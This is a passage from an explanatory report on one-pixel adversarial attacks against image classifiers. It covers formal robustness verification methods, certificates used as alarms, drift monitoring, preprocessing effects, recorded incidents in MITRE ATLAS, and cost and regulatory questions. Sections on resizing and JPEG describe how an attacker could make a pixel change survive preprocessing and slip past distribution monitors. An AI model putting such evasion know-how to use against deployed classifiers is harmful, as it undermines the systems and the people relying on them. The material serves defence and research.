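Exact verification leaves the classifier unchanged. The verifier has to show that the correct class scores higher than every other class under every permitted change. It treats each colour channel as a continuous range, so it can check all 16.8 million colours at one pixel position as a single problem. Verifying one-pixel changes then means solving 1,024 such problems, one for each position in the image.

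The basic tool is bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, illustrate it with three inputs that can range from −1 to 1 and currently equal −0.3, 0 and 0.65. One neuron computes

$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3,$$

which is 3.95 for these inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the neuron's lowest value is therefore −12. If only two may change, it is −10.6, because only the two largest reductions count. For $k$ altered pixels in general, the lowest value of such a sum is its current value minus the $k$ largest reductions. For a colour image, the verifier first adds up the reductions from a pixel's three channels.

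Most networks also contain rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero. The verifier encloses each rectifier between straight lines so that it can continue with simple sums. The resulting bounds are valid but loose, and they get looser from layer to layer. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's small example, the goal is to prove that the final output is never negative. Letting all inputs vary gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove this, but letting only two vary gives 0.05, which completes the proof.

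These bounds alone usually fail on real networks, even for one pixel. The next table covers the first 100 test images for five networks. The third column comes from Calzone, an exact verifier described below.

| Network | Correctly classified | Robust to every one-pixel change | Proved by bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
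| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The CIFAR-10 row gives the true strength of the one-pixel attack on one network, something a search cannot measure. For 61 of the 70 correctly classified images, no change to a single pixel succeeds, however many queries the attacker makes. The other nine, about 13 per cent, are presumably vulnerable. With so few images, the rate for the whole test set could be from about 7 to 23 per cent. Su and colleagues' searches succeeded on 22.60 to 35.20 per cent of images, but they attacked different networks, and the network here had been trained on PGD images.

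### Covering designs

When several pixels can change, checking each combination of positions separately takes too long, because a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion groups of five pixels. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen addressed this with Calzone, presented at the programming-languages conference SPLASH in 2023.

Calzone proves robustness for larger sets of pixels. If the answer stays the same when all 50 pixels in a set vary freely, it also stays the same when any five of them change. The verifier then needs a collection of sets in which every group of five pixels lies inside at least one set. Mathematicians call this a covering design. A well-known example for seven pixels and groups of two consists of the sets

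$$123,\quad 145,\quad 167,\quad 246,\quad 257,\quad 347,\quad 356.$$

Every one of the 21 possible pairs appears in one of these sets, so seven proofs replace 21.

Larger sets reduce the number of proofs dramatically. A set of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million groups of five, so covering a 28 by 28 image takes at least 1.15 million sets. With sets of 100 pixels, the minimum falls to about 32,000. But the more pixels vary at once, the looser the bounds become and the more often a proof fails. Calzone balances the two effects as follows:

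1. It samples sets of different sizes and measures how often their proofs succeed and how long they take.
2. From these measurements, it calculates which set sizes should give the shortest total time.
3. It tries to prove each set robust. If a proof fails, it covers that set with smaller sets and tries those.
4. If a set has shrunk to exactly $k$ pixels and still fails, it passes the set to an exact solver, which considers whether each rectifier is on or off. The solver either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example.

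*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces CoVerD, which starts from coverings whose sets differ in size. It predicts the set sizes for several candidate coverings and picks one before constructing it. Within 42 minutes, CoVerD proved some images robust to six altered pixels.

CoVerD originally let every pixel in a set vary, although the attacker may change only $k$ of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the tighter bounds that count only the $k$ largest reductions. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, these bounds made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times faster. The experiments still used eight graphics processors and allowed up to five hours per image.

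### Branching on the pixels that change

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, by letting the verifier assume that a particular pixel is among those altered without specifying the others.

Suppose an image has five pixels, A to E, and an attacker may change two of them. The margin is 14, and changing the pixels can lower it by at most 9, 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively. Changing A and B could lower the margin to −3, so a single bound covering all pairs can't certify the image. If C is one of the changed pixels, the worst partner for it is A, and the margin is still at least $14 - 4 - 9 = 1$. This rules out all four pairs that include C. The same calculation works for D and E, which leaves only the pair A and B for the exact solver. In a real network, assuming that a particular pixel is changed also tightens the bounds inside the network.

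FocusBranch combines this method with covering designs. It first samples some subproblems, then chooses the starting point with the shortest predicted time. Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table totals their results and compares them with CoVerD using the tighter bounds.

| Altered pixels | Cases to prove | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with tighter bounds |
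|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The new way of dividing the problem accounts for only part of the improvement. FocusBranch also processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, which the other verifier cannot do. Deng and colleagues attribute the gains on convolutional networks to this parallel processing.

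These success rates also exclude images for which an attack was already known. One convolutional MNIST network classified 98 images correctly. For three altered pixels, Deng and colleagues already knew an attack on 11 of these images and proved the other 87 robust, taking an average of 7.5 seconds per proof. For six pixels, they knew an attack on 34, proved 49 robust, and could not decide the remaining 15.

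There is much less evidence for colour photographs. Deng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten images, with three altered pixels. Of the nine images that the network classified correctly, four had a known attack, four were proved robust in about five minutes each, and one remained undecided.

### A certificate as an alarm

Certificates can also detect attacks. If an attacker changes the classifier's answer by changing one pixel, the altered image cannot have a valid one-pixel certificate, because the original is one pixel away and gets a different answer. An operator who flags every uncertified image therefore catches every successful one-pixel attack, even if the attacker knows the method.

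The false alarms come from clean images that are one pixel away from a different answer. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table of one-pixel results, this would be about 13 per cent of correctly classified images. That is too many for most uses, but this alarm misses no attack within its limit, unlike the detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded. With randomized ablation, the alarm needs extra computation, because Levine and Feizi sample the votes for a certificate separately from those that decide the answer. They use 1,000 votes to pick the leading class and 10,000 more to set a lower bound on its share. Each attack image also has up to a 5 per cent chance of being certified by mistake.

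### Limits of the guarantees

Exact verification works only for small networks. The largest network Deng and colleagues tested has 34,688 neurons, and they proved eight of nine images robust to three altered pixels, in about 13 minutes each. By comparison, the first layer alone of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 produces 65,536 values. Randomized ablation has no such size limit because its proof uses only the votes, not the network's structure, but it requires 10,000 times as much computation for every answer.

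A certificate also applies to only one image. The share of certified images in a test set depends on the input distribution, and an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will choose one without a certificate. A certificate doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answer is right. If the classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a cat as a dog, a certificate proves only that the label will stay the same under the pixel changes it covers.

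A certificate for seven pixels does not rule out an attack that changes eight, however faint the change. Brightening every value in a photograph by one level out of 255 is invisible to a person but changes all 1,024 pixels, far more than any of these certificates cover.

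## Evidence from deployed systems

According to Pullu and colleagues, companies mostly monitor their machine-learning systems one feature at a time, because such tests require few resources and are easy to report. Their tests on Trendyol's data show what monitoring involves at full scale. The data are tables rather than images, but the same difficulties apply to images.

### What a production monitor computes

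The Trendyol table feeds a live recommendation system. Of its 158 columns that hold a single number, 148 were zero in every row, including those meant to record user actions and shopping carts. A drift monitor would detect no change in such a column, because the reference data and the new data both contain only zeros. Pullu and colleagues kept the ten columns that varied and added an artificial yes-or-no outcome, which they could alter to simulate drift.

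They divided the rows into 50 groups of about 2.75 million and compared each group with a fixed reference sample using five statistics. Two of these, projected Kolmogorov-Smirnov and sliced Wasserstein, combine the columns in random proportions and then compare the resulting numbers.

| Test | Rows used per group | Time per group | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each column | 20,000 | 0.07 s | 100% |
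| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, projected | 20,000 | 0.63 s | 100% |
| MMD, exact | 3,000 | 36.2 s | 98.4% |
| MMD, approximate | all | 2.7 s | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | all | 5.5 s | 10.0% |

This was an offline experiment, and Pullu and colleagues give no schedule for live monitoring. The approximate MMD test takes under three seconds per group, so computing time would not stop a company from running it every hour.

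Tests on single columns miss changes in how columns relate to each other. Suppose two yes-or-no columns are each "yes" half the time, and their values always match before a change and always differ after it. Each column still looks the same by itself. Pullu and colleagues tested this weakness on five families of artificial data streams, in which the link between the inputs and the correct class changed but the inputs did not. The usual single-column tests missed the change in four families, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column missed it in two. The tests that combined columns detected it in all five, but their columns included the class label, which an image monitor usually lacks.

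Ordinary variation in the data also caused a problem. One unaltered group of rows had product collections that were 19 per cent larger on average than those in the other groups, and similarity scores that were 11 to 13 per cent lower. Its MMD statistic was about 20 times the usual value. Pullu and colleagues set their alarm threshold at 0.003 for the squared MMD, using 29 unaltered groups that included this one.

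With that threshold, the approximate MMD test missed the weaker changes, including one that altered about 39,000 rows in each fully affected group. Larger groups probably would not have helped, because the threshold had to allow for real differences between groups as well as sampling error.

The earlier estimate for one-pixel images gave a squared MMD of at most 0.0000086, about 1/350 of Trendyol's threshold, when the altered position does not depend on the picture. The ratio is only a rough guide because Trendyol's threshold is for sales data, but the operator of any image stream whose content changes from day to day will have to raise the threshold in the same way.

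Companies install these monitors to notice drift and data faults, such as a change in what customers buy or a broken data feed, which usually affect many inputs at once. A monitor that reports a camera sending black frames works as intended, even if it misses a few altered pixels. In the same study's reproduction of the image tests from *Failing Loudly*, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels detected none of the FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000.

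### Getting an altered pixel to the model

A one-pixel attacker has to change the digital image after the camera captures it, because a sticker on a real object covers a different group of pixels whenever the camera moves. The change also has to survive any preprocessing before classification. In Vargas and Su's experiments, about two thirds of attacks failed when the altered pixel moved by a single position.

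In a review, Morshed and colleagues report a physical attack on traffic-sign recognition that succeeded 25 per cent of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. This is weak evidence because the review cites the wrong paper for the attack.

Resizing can remove a one-pixel change almost completely. If a system crops a photograph to 3,000 by 3,000 pixels and shrinks it to 224 by 224 by averaging, each pixel in the small image combines about 179 original pixels. Changing one original pixel from black to white therefore moves the result by only 1.4 levels out of 255. An attacker who knows the procedure can instead recolour the whole block of 179 pixels. The classifier then receives a one-pixel change, although the uploaded file contains a much larger one. Some programs shrink an image by keeping one pixel from each block, so a single altered pixel is either kept unchanged or discarded.

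JPEG compression weakens a one-pixel change but may not remove it. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A lone bright pixel contributes a little to nearly every pattern, and many of these contributions round to zero.

For example, an attacker might raise one pixel near the middle of a uniform block from a grey level of 100 to 233. With the standard table of steps for brightness, which many programs use at quality 50, only 14 of the 64 contributions survive. After decompression, the pixel is at about level 160, so the change has shrunk from 133 levels to about 60, and faint ripples appear around the pixel. Whether this smaller change still fools the classifier depends on the image.

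Most published experiments on compression test attacks that change every pixel slightly. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that recompression often undid small FGSM changes but failed against larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000 restored more accuracy than JPEG, especially at high compression. According to Morshed and colleagues, JPEG at quality 20 cut FGSM's success rate to 12.5 per cent but left visible artefacts.

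These results may not hold for one-pixel attacks, because a one-pixel change is large at the point where it occurs. Compression is also an unreliable defence against dense changes. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often fails to remove the attack. It also cites Shin and Song, who made adversarial examples that survive JPEG compression. A one-pixel attacker could try the same by compressing every candidate image before the classifier scores it.

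The order of the steps also matters, because a change made to the image after compression doesn't have to survive it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies this case on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and argues that compressing first makes attacks stronger. The comparison is harder to interpret because the paper describes the attack budgets as identical but lists default FGSM limits of 0.01 for ordinary images and 0.02 for compressed ones.

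A hospital scan stored without lossy compression would preserve an altered pixel exactly, but the attacker would still need access to the scan. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that editing the patient's record achieves the same result as changing a medical image undetected, with considerably less effort. High success rates against medical classifiers in the laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. Accidental damage may be the more practical concern, since hardware noise, as Morshed and colleagues note, can also corrupt single pixels.

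Access is much easier when the attacker owns the camera. A bank that verifies customers through a phone app receives whatever image the phone sends, and a modified phone can send a prepared file instead of a live picture. Criminals have already done this, though not to change single pixels.

### Recorded attacks

ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, is the main public record of attacks on AI systems. It includes real incidents and tests in which researchers attack a system. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report on a project that added more than 20 case studies and expanded ATLAS's coverage of language models and AI agents.

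PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model*, an unofficial copy of ATLAS records, lists 17 cases linked to evading a model, of which five are incidents and twelve are exercises. None of the summaries describes a one-pixel attack. In the closest exercise, Microsoft testers used an automated system to keep altering an image until a model misclassified it. The summary does not give the number of pixels changed.

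The incident closest to a one-pixel attack occurred in 2022, when fraudsters edited company logos by hand on fake login pages. The edited logos fooled the image model that detects imitations of known brands, but other parts of the same security product flagged the pages. An attack that defeats one classifier may therefore achieve little against a system that combines several kinds of evidence.

In the most expensive case, two people in China used a hijacked camera to pass a facial recognition check and enter a local government's tax system, where they issued false invoices. MITRE puts the losses at over $77 million. Raff and colleagues write that the pair used stolen photographs and deepfakes. The pair did not use a one-pixel attack, although they had the access to digital images that it requires.

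In another case, a man in California filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the matching wig for each selfie that the identity service ID.me compared with the licence. Both pictures showed the same man, so a face matcher that accepted them was correct. The weak point was the acceptance of forged documents, so a monitor for unusual images or classifier errors would have had little to detect.

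Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks in ATLAS, removed cases that had no independent documentation or relied on human effort alone, and added prominent published attacks. This gave them eight examples, six of which were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned. Raff and colleagues think attacks in the wild are rare because attackers seldom know enough about the model. In one set of tests, attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with complete knowledge.

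The absence of reported one-pixel attacks is only moderate evidence that nobody uses them. ATLAS can list only what someone noticed and made public, and a misclassification caused by an attack looks much like an ordinary mistake. But attackers who want money have had easier methods, and they used those in the recorded cases.

### Whether protection is worth its cost

If attacks are rare, a hardened classifier can cause more errors than it prevents. Raff and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening it, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack fools the ordinary classifier, none gets past the hardened one beyond its usual error rate, and all errors cost the same, the two classifiers are equally good when

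$$A\,p = z.$$

With 95 per cent accuracy and 1 per cent attacks, the hardened classifier has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

Real hardened classifiers still fail under attack, so the model needs a correction. Zhong and Liu's sTRADES training, for example, lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.9 to 89.8 per cent and raised accuracy with 20 altered pixels from 0 to 61.7 per cent. If an error caused by an attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point is

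$$0.041\,(1-p) = 0.617\,c\,p.$$

If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, sTRADES is worthwhile only if more than about 6 per cent of inputs are attacks. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.07 per cent. These thresholds leave out the cost of training, and the 61.7 per cent is an upper limit. Raff and colleagues recommend considering robust models mainly for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

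For everyone else they suggest cheaper measures, such as requiring users to register, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its answers by hand, which measures the error rate directly. If reviewers who can recognise an attack check 300 random answers and find no attacks, the share of attacks is probably below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Finding much rarer attacks requires a much larger sample.

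### What the law and technical guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. It names adversarial examples and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. Detection is one of several duties, and the article does not treat distribution monitoring, or any other single measure, as sufficient.

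These duties do not apply yet. Amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences intended as voluntary guidance. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an input and picks the most common label) and formal verification, but not distribution monitoring, as the most resilient defences against attacks that alter a model's inputs.

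PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS lists six measures against evasion: detecting adversarial inputs, detecting deepfakes, restoring inputs before classification, hardening the model, combining several models, and using more than one kind of sensor. With a camera and a radar, for instance, an altered pixel in the camera image doesn't affect the radar reading of the same scene.
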